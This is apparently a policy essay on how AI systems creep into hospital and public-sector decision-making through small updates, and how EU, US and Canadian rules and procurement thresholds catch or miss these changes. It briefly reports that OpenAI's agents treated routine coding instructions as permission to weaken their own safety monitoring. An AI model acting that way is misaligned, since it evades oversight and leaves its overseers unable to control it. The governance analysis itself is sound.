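A software supplier can add AI to a product that its customers bought years ago. A records system may start offering to summarise files, or an email program may start drafting replies, without anyone in the organisation signing anything. Procurement rules mostly apply at purchase, when a buyer can ask questions, compare suppliers and decline to buy. A routine update involves no purchase decision, so the change may get only as much attention as someone gives the release notes.

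Europe, the United States and Canada all have rules that require someone to disclose a change to an AI system or reassess the system afterwards. How well these rules work against creeping automation depends on whether they cover the combined effect of multiple changes and how much people rely on the system, and on whether the buyer can refuse or reverse an update.

### The EU's substantial modification

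The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, welfare benefits and the triage of emergency patients. Before selling such a system, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this assessment itself.

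Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A provider can therefore avoid later assessments by planning changes in advance. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider already described in its technical file don't count as substantial. American change control plans for medical devices (PCCPs) work similarly, except that the FDA reads the plans before authorising them.

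The definition refers to "a change" and doesn't mention accumulated changes. An update that takes a system below one of the requirements is substantial however small it is, so the requirements act as a fixed limit. But few of them set a numerical threshold. For example, people must be able to oversee the system effectively and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. Ten changes to a screen could each make that slightly harder, and the provider would have to judge which of them, if any, affected compliance.

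Under Article 25, anyone, including a buyer, who substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. If a hospital buys a chatbot to write letters and staff start using it to rank patients by urgency, the hospital may become the provider of a triage system and be responsible for its conformity assessment. The chatbot's supplier must help by providing information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. Suppliers of general-purpose software therefore have good reason to include this restriction in their terms.

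Article 25 is better than the American device rules in one respect, because it covers a change of use by the buyer even if the product stays the same. But somebody at the hospital has to recognise the change, and the consequences of doing so give the hospital a reason not to look closely. The article also doesn't cover growing reliance within the same purpose, such as when nurses stop reading the notes and simply follow a score that the supplier sold as a suggestion.

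Article 27 fills part of that gap. Public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, must assess how most Annex III systems could affect people's rights before first using them. The assessment must describe how staff will oversee the system, and the organisation must update the assessment when it considers that description out of date. A public hospital that cut the nurses who check urgency scores should therefore revise its assessment, but it does not have to restore the posts.

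These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for regulated products. The National Law Review reported that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Systems already on the market on those dates come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change. A supplier to private companies therefore has a reason to sell early and then change the product slowly.

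### Six exempt tools in one office

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a use listed in Annex III from high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect departures from past patterns of decisions, or prepare material for an assessment. The exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically. An urgency score evaluates a patient's health, so it probably counts as profiling. A summary of the patient's notes is more likely to qualify for the exemption.

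The exemption makes sense for single tools, since otherwise a benefits office might need a conformity assessment for a program that tidies up its letters. Now suppose an invented benefits office adds six tools over three years:

| Tool | Likely ground for exemption |
|---|---|
| Translates claimants' documents | Preparation |
| Sorts claims by type | Narrow procedural task |
| Finds duplicate claims | Narrow procedural task |
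| Summarises each file | Preparation |
| Improves the wording of decision letters | Improving finished work |
| Warns when a decision departs from the office's usual pattern | Detecting departures |

An officer now reads a summary of a translated file and drafts a decision, then gets a warning if the decision is unusual. She may never open the original documents. She still decides every claim, but software has selected most of what she knows about it, and the warning pushes her towards whatever the office decided before.

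Whether the exemption applies depends on how the tools are divided into systems. A supplier that sells all six as one product has to assess their combined influence, which would be hard to call immaterial, but if six suppliers sell one tool each, they can all honestly document that their own tool qualifies. The Act requires that documentation, and the 2024 text also requires providers to register exempt systems in an EU database. But the entries describe products, so an inspector couldn't tell from them that one office was using six exempt tools.

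### When American agencies must look again

American federal agencies already work under two memoranda that Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued on 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually called M-25-21, set the rules for using AI. Its companion, M-25-22, covers buying AI.

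Under M-25-21, AI is "high-impact" when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on things such as people's rights, benefits, health or safety. This applies with or without human oversight. Some uses are presumed to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis and risk assessment, so a triage score at a federal veterans' hospital would normally qualify. An official who disagrees must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

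This definition is close to a test of real authority, because it depends on the basis for a decision rather than on who signs it. The memorandum doesn't explain how to identify that basis, but an agency could hide the score until nurses have made their own judgments. If nurses who disagreed with the tool usually switched to its answer, the agency would struggle to argue that the score was a minor input. The definition works less well for the benefits office, where perhaps none of the six tools is a principal basis for any decision.

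Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on the public. Someone in the agency who took no part in developing the system reviews it, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The assessment must also include a reassessment schedule and requirements for reassessing the system after a "significant modification", which covers a change to the AI, or to the conditions or context of its use, that alters its impact enough to leave "prior evaluations, training, or documentation misleading".

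This may be the best trigger for creeping automation in any current rule on AI. It compares the system with its last evaluation, so twenty small updates can count together once the evaluation no longer describes what the agency is using. It also covers changes in context, such as removing a second nurse when the assessment assumed she would check each score. But it misses that change if the assessment never mentioned her, and the agency judges for itself when an assessment has become misleading.

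Vought's M-25-21 also requires agencies to monitor for changes in the system and the context of its use, and to periodically train and assess the people who operate it. An agency could assess operators with seeded test cases, but an annual quiz would probably satisfy the requirement too. Since April 2026, agencies have had to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work, but must recertify the waiver each year. Pilots of "limited scale and duration" are exempt, but the memo sets no numerical limit on either.

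The memorandum excludes software that only follows rules written by people, but it covers functions that are "reliant on AI". It should therefore cover simple rules that act on an AI score, including two of the emergency department's changes, sorting the waiting list by score and letting patients with low scores skip the second check. The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems. The president's June memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered a separate policy for those, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026).

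### What agencies ask of their suppliers

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) sets rules for AI contracts where an agency invited bids on or after 30 September 2025, and for older contracts renewed or extended since then. A contract must let the agency evaluate the AI regularly, for example every quarter. When an agency runs its own evaluation, it must use test data that it has defined, and the supplier shouldn't have access to that data. The memorandum also encourages agencies to require suppliers either to meet performance standards before releasing a new version or to go back to the old version if the new one falls short.

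The wording on new features is much weaker. Agencies "should consider, where relevant," requiring notice before a supplier adds AI to something they already use. Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition* says the 2024 guidance, which this memorandum replaced, had contractors notify the agency and get its acceptance before integrating new AI features. Under the current text, an agency that follows the advice learns about a new feature but gains no right to refuse it.

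The purchasing rules also exclude common commercial products with AI embedded in them. Agencies consider whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. A word processor that suggests text would probably be excluded. If it later started drafting the reasons for refusing a benefit claim, the exclusion would probably still apply, because the product would still be widely available and people would still use it to type letters. The rules on use in M-25-21 might cover the drafting function, because whether AI is "high-impact" depends on its output, although one of that memorandum's definitions repeats the exclusion.

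The timing of assessments is a problem even for products that the rules clearly cover. FAS, an American science-policy think tank, found that agencies and suppliers struggle to work out at what stage of a purchase the risk and impact assessments should happen. An update to a product already in use falls outside those stages.

### Notice of a new model

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, has written a contract clause for large language models. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the clause would take effect on 19 October 2026 and remain policy until the agency withdraws it or turns it into a formal regulation. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

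The clause covers some of the software that M-25-22 leaves out. It applies when a language model is a material feature of a product and handles government data, and it includes document and productivity tools, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The June draft had excluded models embedded in common commercial products, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The final clause does not apply if the government neither needs nor uses the model's functions. A careful buyer would specify that it applies again if an update adds such functions.

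A supplier has seven days to report a material change that "materially increases" bias in the output, weakens the safeguards or makes the model less accurate. This requirement does not cover improvements, although a better tool can lead people to check it less, or gradual decline. If a supplier considers a loss of two percentage points of accuracy material, twelve monthly updates that each lose half a point would lower accuracy by six points without a report.

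The June draft also required 30 days' notice of any planned material change, including replacing a model. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes the clause as combining notice of a model change with access to the new model and testing by the buyer. This combination is the most useful part for other buyers because early access lets an office run last month's cases through the new model and see which answers differ, while notice alone gives only the date of the change.

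The clause lets the government suspend its use of a model at any time and overrides conflicting terms of service. But if the supplier has retired the old version, an agency that suspends the new one will have no version to use, and an office that has already cut its staff may not be able to do the work without one.

FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services, sorts changes into classes. The notification standard it introduced in 2025 works roughly like this:

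| Class | Example | Notice to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Regular patching | None |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without sending federal data to new services | Within 10 business days afterwards |
| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way | 30 business days before, with final plans 10 business days before |
| Change of impact category | Raising the security level of the whole service | New assessment |

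The standard also asks suppliers to let agencies opt out of transformative changes where feasible. Its classes of change are reasonable for security, since a new model on the same servers may not put data at greater risk. But the new model can still give different answers, and the agency may be told of the change up to two weeks after staff have started acting on those answers. The standard also doesn't count a long series of adaptive changes as a transformative one.

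The Pentagon's September 2026 instruction on software covers changes that AI helps to write. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Teams must treat code from AI as unverified and record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. They must also keep monitoring how AI-enabled capabilities perform in operation.

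Those records would help investigators trace a fault, but the approval concerns whether the code is sound. In the invented drone example, the software started alerting the operator to likely targets, so she stopped watching the video. A programmer could correctly approve the code for that release without asking whether the operator should keep watching. Reviewers may also have a lot of AI-written code to read, and the testers of Claude Code approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

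### Canada scores the whole system

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. It includes systems that follow hand-written rules, which the American memoranda mostly leave out. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The questions cover the stakes for the people affected, the data, and whether the system assists or replaces an official. The score, as a share of the maximum, determines the impact level:

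| Level | Score | Expected effect of decisions | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief | Software alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible | Software alone |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | A person must make the final decision |

The department must publish the results and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Each update scores the whole system as it now stands, so small changes add up. Suppose a system starts at 30% and each change adds 4 points. After five changes it scores 50%. The sixth raises it to 54%, which is level III, where software can no longer decide alone. This is the only rule here under which accumulated changes can automatically return a decision to a person.

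Departments can avoid the requirement in several ways. A department that takes enough precautions gets a 15% reduction in its score, which would bring the system at 54% back under the threshold and remove the need for a human decision. Separate systems are also scored separately, even if the same official uses both. And a change in how much officials rely on a system doesn't count as a change in its functions or scope. At level III a person must make the final decision, but an official who accepts every recommendation within seconds formally meets that requirement.

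The directive binds departments rather than suppliers, but it requires departments to secure the right to test proprietary systems, including every released version. This right is mainly for audits and court cases. It could also help a department return to an earlier version after a bad update, because someone has to keep the old versions available for testing.

There is little evidence of compliance. In December 2023, GAO reported that only 5 of the 20 federal agencies with AI uses to list had provided comprehensive information in their required inventories. The other 15 inventories had gaps or errors. The current memoranda came later and kept the annual inventory requirement. In Canada, researchers led by Joanna Redden of Western University counted 303 automated tools across the federal government in 2024, when departments had published fewer than twenty impact assessments. Many of the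 tools wouldn't need an assessment, because they predate the directive or don't help decide anything about a person, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Both counts covered whether documents existed and were complete. A harder test would be to check whether anyone reopened the assessments of systems that have changed a lot.

### Terms a buyer could write

The rules leave different gaps for a contract to fill:

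| Rule | Adds changes together? | Considers reliance? | Can the buyer refuse or reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not expressly | Partly | No such right |
| M-25-21 | In effect, against the last evaluation | Yes, if the evaluation described it | Can stop using the AI |
| M-25-22 | No | No | Only if the agency negotiates it |
| GSA clause | No | No | Can suspend use |
| FedRAMP | No | No | Opt-out from the largest changes, where feasible |
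| Pentagon instruction | No | No | Can reject AI-written changes to critical functions |
| Canada's directive | Yes, within one system | Only the official's formal role | Can test old versions |

A hospital or a benefits office could ask for terms along these lines:

| Purpose | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Notice | The supplier will give 30 days' written notice before changing the model, its instructions or its default settings. |
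| New features | Any feature that recommends, ranks, decides or acts will arrive switched off, and only the buyer may switch it on. |
| Testing | During the notice period, the buyer may run its own cases through the new version. The supplier will not keep or reuse them. |
| Refusal | The buyer may stay on its present version for six months after the notice. |
| Reversal | The buyer may return to the previous version within three months of an update. |
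| Accumulation | Each notice will list all changes since the version the buyer last assessed, and compare the two versions on the same cases. |
| Reliance | The supplier will provide a log of each recommendation, what the user did with it and how long that took. |
| Security | The supplier may install urgent security fixes at once if they contain no other change. |

The accumulation term gives the buyer a fixed baseline, and the supplier only has to keep a list and rerun a test. Testing needn't take the buyer long either. If a hospital runs 500 old cases through both versions and they disagree on 40, a senior nurse who spends five minutes on each disagreement needs less than three and a half hours. She would miss any case that both versions got wrong, but those errors were already present in the earlier version.

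The right to refuse an update is more expensive. If a supplier updates its product every month and customers can hold back for six months, the supplier may have to keep seven versions running, and it will charge for that. Many suppliers also rent their model from another company and can't promise to keep a version longer than that company does. Zava recommends borrowing the structure of the GSA clause without assuming that a private buyer has the GSA's bargaining power. Several hospitals buying together would have more bargaining power than one buying alone.

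Someone at the hospital also has to run the test on the new version within the 30 days. If nobody does, the new version takes effect when the time is up, much as the emergency department's software orders tests unless someone cancels them. For a tool that affects patients, a safer default is to hold each update until a named person accepts it in writing, though the supplier is likely to resist this.

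## How are review thresholds avoided, waived or ignored?

If a hospital requires a review of every large change, the people who report changes have a reason to keep each reported change small. The best evidence of this comes from public purchasing, where officials estimate a contract's value in advance and the estimate determines which procedure they must follow.

### Counting contracts on both sides of a line

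In July 2006 the Czech Republic introduced a simplified procedure for public contracts below certain values. Any firm could bid on contracts above those values, but officials could choose which firms to invite for the smaller ones, as long as they invited at least five. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, Palguta and Pertold (2017) found that contracts then clustered just below the new thresholds.

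The figures below come from an earlier draft, Palguta and Pertold's *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), which also explains the method. Palguta and Pertold sorted contracts by estimated value into bins about $12,500 wide. Expensive contracts are rarer than cheap ones, so the counts should fall smoothly as values rise. They fitted a curve to the counts, leaving out the three bins just below the threshold, and used it to predict how many contracts those bins would otherwise have held. Economists call the surplus over this prediction bunching, and Palguta and Pertold use it as their estimate of manipulation.

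| Type of contract | Surplus just below the threshold | Actual number compared with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 581 | About 4 times |
| Services | 501 | About 2 times |
| Goods | 282 | About 1.7 times |

The surplus comes to about 11% of all contracts awarded under the simplified procedure. Public bodies are unlikely to have just happened to need things at those prices, because there was no significant surplus in 2005, before the thresholds existed, and in later years the cluster of construction contracts stayed at the legal limit instead of rising with building costs. A second method, which compared the same bins before and after the reform, gave smaller estimates, but the number of contracts in the last bin still more than doubled for all three types.

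Some of this was probably corrupt. The manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to firms with anonymous owners. Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found that Hungarian officials also set contract values to avoid auctions, and that the extra discretion led to higher prices and less productive contractors. Changing the Czech thresholds in 2012 and 2016 didn't stop the practice. Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025), in *Discretion and political favoritism*, found construction contracts clustered just below the thresholds both before and after the changes.

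Officials also bunch contracts just below thresholds when they have no favourites to reward. National agencies in Colombia must hold an auction for every purchase in the public system, but the auctions become more elaborate above each of two thresholds. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) compared agencies with similar budgets but different thresholds. Just below the lower threshold, the surplus of contracts was 60% of the number that the comparison agencies awarded in the same range of values. Just below the upper threshold the surplus was 27%, but the shortfall above it was 48%. Ivars and Olave Cruz infer that some agencies gave up on the purchase, so a threshold can prevent changes as well as lead officials to disguise them.

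An agency can stay below a limit by splitting a purchase or by lowering its estimated cost. Suppose the limit is $7,112 and a purchase would cost $7,250. Dividing it into two contracts of $3,625 each is illegal, but estimating the cost at $6,900 is not. Lowering the estimate was the main method at the lower threshold. A ban on splitting, like the EU's for bank models, would not prevent it.

The invented hospital should expect the same behaviour around its 5-point threshold. A department that thinks a new tool will automate 6% of decisions can write down 4.9%, and nobody can check that figure against a market price. A fixed baseline removes the benefit of splitting a change, but not the benefit of understating it. If the emergency department had reported each of its seven 4-point changes as 2 points, the fixed baseline would have triggered two reviews instead of three. To catch this, the hospital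 would have to measure the shift from its logs after each change rather than rely on the department's estimate.

A regulator that collected reports from many hospitals could also repeat the Czech test. If it expected about 10 changes of between 4 and 5 points, based on the surrounding bins, and hospitals reported 30, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference, because such a count typically varies by only about three. A single hospital would have too few changes for the test to work. The test also can't identify which of the 30 reports are false.

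### Exempt by definition, or by label

Officials can avoid a review without falsifying a number by finding a definition that excludes their system. New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool unless someone has audited it for bias and the employer has given the required notices. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023. Under the agency's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence. An employer that gives the score and the interview equal weight on paper can therefore consider its tool exempt, even if its managers nearly always hire whoever scores highest.

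Few employers have published audits. About ten weeks after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found results from only five companies. *Null Compliance* (2024) later examined 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not use automated hiring tools and each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. The law is very hard to enforce because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the rule.

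Calling a change maintenance or a minor redesign has a similar effect, as with the temporary pipe at Flixborough and Olympus's sealed duodenoscope. These are individual cases, and it would be hard to count how often this happens, because changes that staff log as maintenance look like real maintenance in the records. AI agents can make the same kind of error. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

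Those in charge can also avoid reviews by raising the threshold. IACRC's *Red Flag*, guidance for fraud investigators, describes officials who raise the limit for contracts without competition from $50,000 to $100,000. A hospital that raised its threshold from 5 points to 10 would need fewer reviews while still following its own policy. Reviews can also be waived, which is especially effective if the waiver never expires. The Pentagon's waivers of weapon reviews, for example, don't have to expire.

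### Changes that nobody records

On 23 September 2024, an AI note-taker joined an online meeting about liver patients at a hospital in Ontario. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that nobody at the meeting had invited it. It joined through the calendar of a doctor who had left fifteen months earlier but was still on the invitation list. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the transcript to 65 people, twelve of whom no longer worked there. The hospital had not decided to use AI in these meetings, so no committee had a change request to review.

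Surveys suggest that health organisations commonly use AI tools that their IT departments haven't approved or don't know about. *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of health organisations deploy tools this way at least sometimes. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers another survey, in which 70% of 151 health leaders had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without the IT department's knowledge. The first survey comes from Imprivata, which sells software for controlling access to hospital systems and benefits if hospitals worry about unapproved AI. Neither figure shows how many decisions the tools affect.

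Estimates for workers in general vary with the question:

- Hale (2026), in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever*, reports that half use unapproved tools every month.
- Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026) gives a figure of 52% from the security company Okta.
- The same article cites a survey of 1,020 employees in which 76% used AI tools they had found themselves. Many of these people weren't breaking a rule, since 41% of those surveyed said their employer had provided no AI tools, training or guidance.

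The largest study, by researchers at Melbourne Business School with the consultancy KPMG, covered 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, according to TechInformed. Almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* adds that 57% hide their use of AI and present its work as their own, and that 66% rely on its output without evaluating its accuracy. These last two figures matter most for creeping automation because an employee who passes on unchecked output as her own has given up real authority, while every record still shows her as the author.

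Some doctors also use unauthorised chatbots for clinical questions. Petersson and Holmén (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, analysed written answers from a survey of 357 Swedish physicians, carried out around the start of 2024. Some used chatbots as a second opinion, for example to suggest possible diagnoses or to help with rare cases. An authority register would list these diagnoses as the doctor's alone. The analysis doesn't measure how many doctors do this, and the tools have changed a great deal since the survey. But the doctors' reasons probably still apply. They wanted to save time and find knowledge that their hospitals' own systems didn't readily provide. Petersson and Holmén conclude that prohibition alone isn't enough. An Okta executive quoted in *Human Resources Director* argues that bans drive the use out of sight.

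Suppliers can also change a system without the change appearing in the customer's records. Anthropic publicly announced its new default for Claude Code, but if a customer's last assessment assumed that a person approved each command, someone there would still have had to read the announcement and reopen the assessment.

### Too many reviews to read

An institution that reviews every change may have too little time to examine each one. Suppose a hospital has 100 AI tools, each updated monthly. A committee that meets for two hours a month would have 72 seconds per update. It could sign off on all 1,200 updates a year on schedule without learning what any of them did.

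People also check less carefully as approvals accumulate. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers refused far fewer of them late in a session than early on. A committee has more time and expertise than a programmer clicking through prompts, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But formal reviews can also become a formality, as the Nimrod's safety case did. If the vast majority of what reviewers see is harmless, they may come to expect that everything will be, which is close to the normalisation of deviance at NASA.

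### When a review costs more than it saves

Opponents of more triggers can make a stronger argument than inconvenience, because people die while an update that would save lives waits for approval. The existing human process may also be worse than the system under review, but nobody has to reapply for permission to keep it. Emergency departments handled more visits after adopting the triage tool that Levin and colleagues studied, and a hospital that spent a year reviewing such a tool would delay that improvement for its patients.

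In an example with invented numbers, 95 of every 100 updates to a hospital's tools each prevent one death a month. The other five each cause four deaths a month for the five months it takes staff to notice and remove them. A review before release catches half of the harmful updates.

| Length of review | Time staff would take to notice harm | Deaths caused by delay | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
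| Two months | Five months | 190 | 50 |
| Half a month | Five months | 48 | 50 |
| Half a month | One month | 48 | 10 |

The two-month review causes almost four times as many deaths as it prevents, while the half-month review causes about as many as it prevents. If good monitoring would reveal harm within a month, even the shorter review does more damage than good, and the hospital should release the update and watch it closely. No hospital knows these numbers precisely, and the case for review would be stronger if a larger share of updates were harmful, but the time reviewers take can matter as much as the number of errors they find.

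Evidence from purchasing supports part of this objection. Colombia's simplest auctions take about two weeks, the next level about four and the most elaborate about nine. Agencies that avoided the heavier procedure at the lower threshold did almost no measurable harm. They attracted as many bidders, didn't favour repeat winners and paid less. Economists writing for VoxEU argue that officials who get round Italy's very strict rules might improve the quality of purchasing, although abuses might also increase. The Czech and Hungarian results are much worse, so avoiding a review isn't generally harmless. The effect depends on whether the review was useful and why people avoided it.

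The usual answer is tiered review, with a short check for minor changes and a full assessment for major ones. Ivars and Olave Cruz recommend a similar approach for purchasing, with the law matching the burden of each procedure to the size of the contract. Tiers would give the hospital's committee time to read the few changes that matter. But each tier adds another threshold that people can stay below, and Colombia's contracts clustered at both of its thresholds. The relative surplus of contracts was larger at the lower threshold, where the next procedure adds about two weeks, compared with about five at the higher one, so a modest extra burden is enough to change behaviour.

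Time limits on reviewers would shorten the delay, but an overloaded committee would approve updates it hadn't reviewed if a missed deadline counted as approval, and could block a good update by doing nothing if it counted as refusal. A better arrangement would pass overdue cases to a named senior manager, who would have to decide and give a reason.

Reversible changes could go through faster, with monitoring instead of a long review beforehand. This is sensible where a hospital can restore both the old software and the old way of working. A supplier can reinstall last month's triage model in an hour, but the hospital can't rehire experienced nurses that quickly, or bring back skills that its remaining staff have stopped practising. A software update that comes with a staffing cut therefore shouldn't qualify for the fast route.

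### Who may start a review

Most of the rules discussed so far let the system's operator or seller, who would also bear the cost of a review, decide whether one is needed. Managers may be the least inclined to ask for one. In a survey reported in Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026), top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over AI security controls. The question was about security rather than decision authority, but the same managers would often decide whether a change needs a review.

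New York offers a rare case of two outside bodies checking the same companies. In December 2025, the state comptroller's office, which audits public agencies, published a study of how the city enforces Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's team found 17 potential cases. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews and the agency's handling of complaints.

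This is good evidence that a second look can help, but weaker evidence that independence does. The 17 cases were only potential breaches, and the auditors may have had more time or looked harder. The city agency was also already independent of the employers. Unlike the agency, though, the auditors had no earlier findings to defend, which suggests that whoever approved the last change shouldn't be the only person able to reopen it.

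An independent body also needs power. According to Palguta and Pertold, the Czech audit office could only make recommendations, while the competition authority, which also oversaw purchasing, had a reputation for being passive. An auditor who can publish a finding but can't order a reassessment may have just as little effect on a hospital. An inspector who can order one would have more effect, but might visit only every few years.

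Frontline staff are the first to know when people stop reading the original notes. But they may have no power to make anyone respond, like the ferry captains who asked for indicator lights before the Herald of Free Enterprise sank. A nurse's request could require the hospital to review a sample of recent cases within a week, while the tool stays in use. Some requests would be mistaken, and some would come from people worried about their jobs, so the first step should be small. Staff would also need protection when a report reveals their own unapproved use of AI, because otherwise those who know most about the unrecorded changes would have the most reason to keep quiet.

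## What rule would catch a cumulative transfer of authority to AI?

The rules for plants, medical devices, weapons and AI systems are easier to compare using a single case, so the table below applies five tests to the seven changes in the invented emergency department. Each entry shows what someone would have to review at that step.

This is a constructed test. The plant and weapons rules don't legally apply to hospitals, and lawyers could argue over several entries. The assumption that every change moves exactly 4% of decisions also makes counting look easier than it is.

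The plant column applies the American rule on management of change (MOC) as if the department were a hazardous process. The category test is adapted from the Pentagon's directive and requires a review once software can choose and act without further human action. The two-baseline test copies the law on weapons costs, with limits of 5 points of change from the latest accepted state and 10 from the last full assessment. The last column assumes that the hospital is public and that the EU AI Act's postponed duties already apply.

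| Change | Plant MOC | FDA test | Category test | Two baselines | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notes summarised | This change | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| 2. Score suggested | This change | The product | Nothing | Nothing | The product |
| 3. Score shown first | This change | Nothing | Nothing | The total | Probably nothing |
| 4. List sorted by score | This change | The product, if the supplier adds the sorting | Nothing | Nothing | Probably nothing |
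| 5. Low scores skip second check | This change | Nothing | The whole system | Nothing | The hospital's rights assessment |
| 6. Tests ordered unless cancelled | This change | The product | The whole system | The total | The product, unless the supplier planned the change |
| 7. Nursing posts cut | Perhaps this change | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | The hospital's rights assessment |

The plant rule produces the most reviews, but each covers a single change, and the five-year revalidation would come too late for changes made over two years. Even the plant rule might not trigger a review of the last change, the staffing cut. Fairfax wrote that a plant needs an MOC review when a staffing cut may leave operators unable to follow existing procedures, and that the new arrangement must be safe in emergencies as well as in normal production. But the fifth change has already removed the second check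 for low-score patients from the hospital's procedures, so the smaller staff may be able to follow the remaining procedures, and the hospital could argue that the cut needs no review.

By contrast, a review under the category test covers everything at once, but happens only after four changes have moved 16% of decisions. A hospital that stopped at the sorted list would never face a review. At the fifth step, managers might also claim that they made the decision themselves by choosing the cut-off score, which would delay the first review until the software ordered tests.

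The two-baseline test triggers a review of the total earliest, at the third change, because the example assigns a number to each step. If the hospital counted only formal authority, only changes 4 to 6 would add to the total, and the first review would come at the sixth.

The EU classification depends on each tool's purpose. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, classes AI that prioritises emergency-department patients as high-risk. It exempts software that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, partly because the official must still review the relevant information in them. The same reasoning would probably exempt the summaries in the emergency department. If the nurse stops reading the original notes, that reason no longer applies, but nobody has to reconsider the exemption.

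*EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes a rule that would help. Under the Commission's non-binding draft guidelines, several AI systems that form part of a larger one may count as a single system, and one high-risk module makes the whole system high-risk. An assessment of the urgency score could therefore cover the summaries too.

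Only the EU's rights assessment would consider the staffing cut alongside the software it affects.

### A trigger in seven parts

A hospital could combine the useful parts of these rules. The numbers in this draft are illustrative:

| Part | Draft rule | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Authority register | Record who or what settles each type of decision, and who approved that. | Nobody can identify a transfer without a record of the earlier arrangement. |
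| Fixed baseline | Compare every proposed change with the last full assessment. | A moving baseline lets small steps accumulate. |
| Weighted count | Add up the authority moved since then, giving more weight to severe and hard-to-reverse changes. Review above 20 points. | A plain count treats a blood test and a staffing cut alike. |
| Ban on splitting | Count all changes to the same decision together, whoever makes them. | Each office or supplier sees only its own part. |
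| Measured tripwires | Review if staff catch 70% of seeded errors where they used to catch 90%. | Authority can move without any change to the system. |
| Calendar review | Hold a short check every three months and a full assessment every year. | People don't register every change. |
| Suspension | Add no further automation to the decision until the review ends. | Managers can otherwise ignore a trigger at no cost. |

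The hospital should run the count before it makes a change, so that a staffing cut is reviewed while the staff are still there.

### What goes in the register

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, proposes a "delegation registry" that records what a team has delegated, how much autonomy the AI has, the reason, and how well the AI has performed. Each piece of work is classified during planning, even if AI only assists, so staff can't delegate something just by failing to mention it. Every output also has a named human owner.

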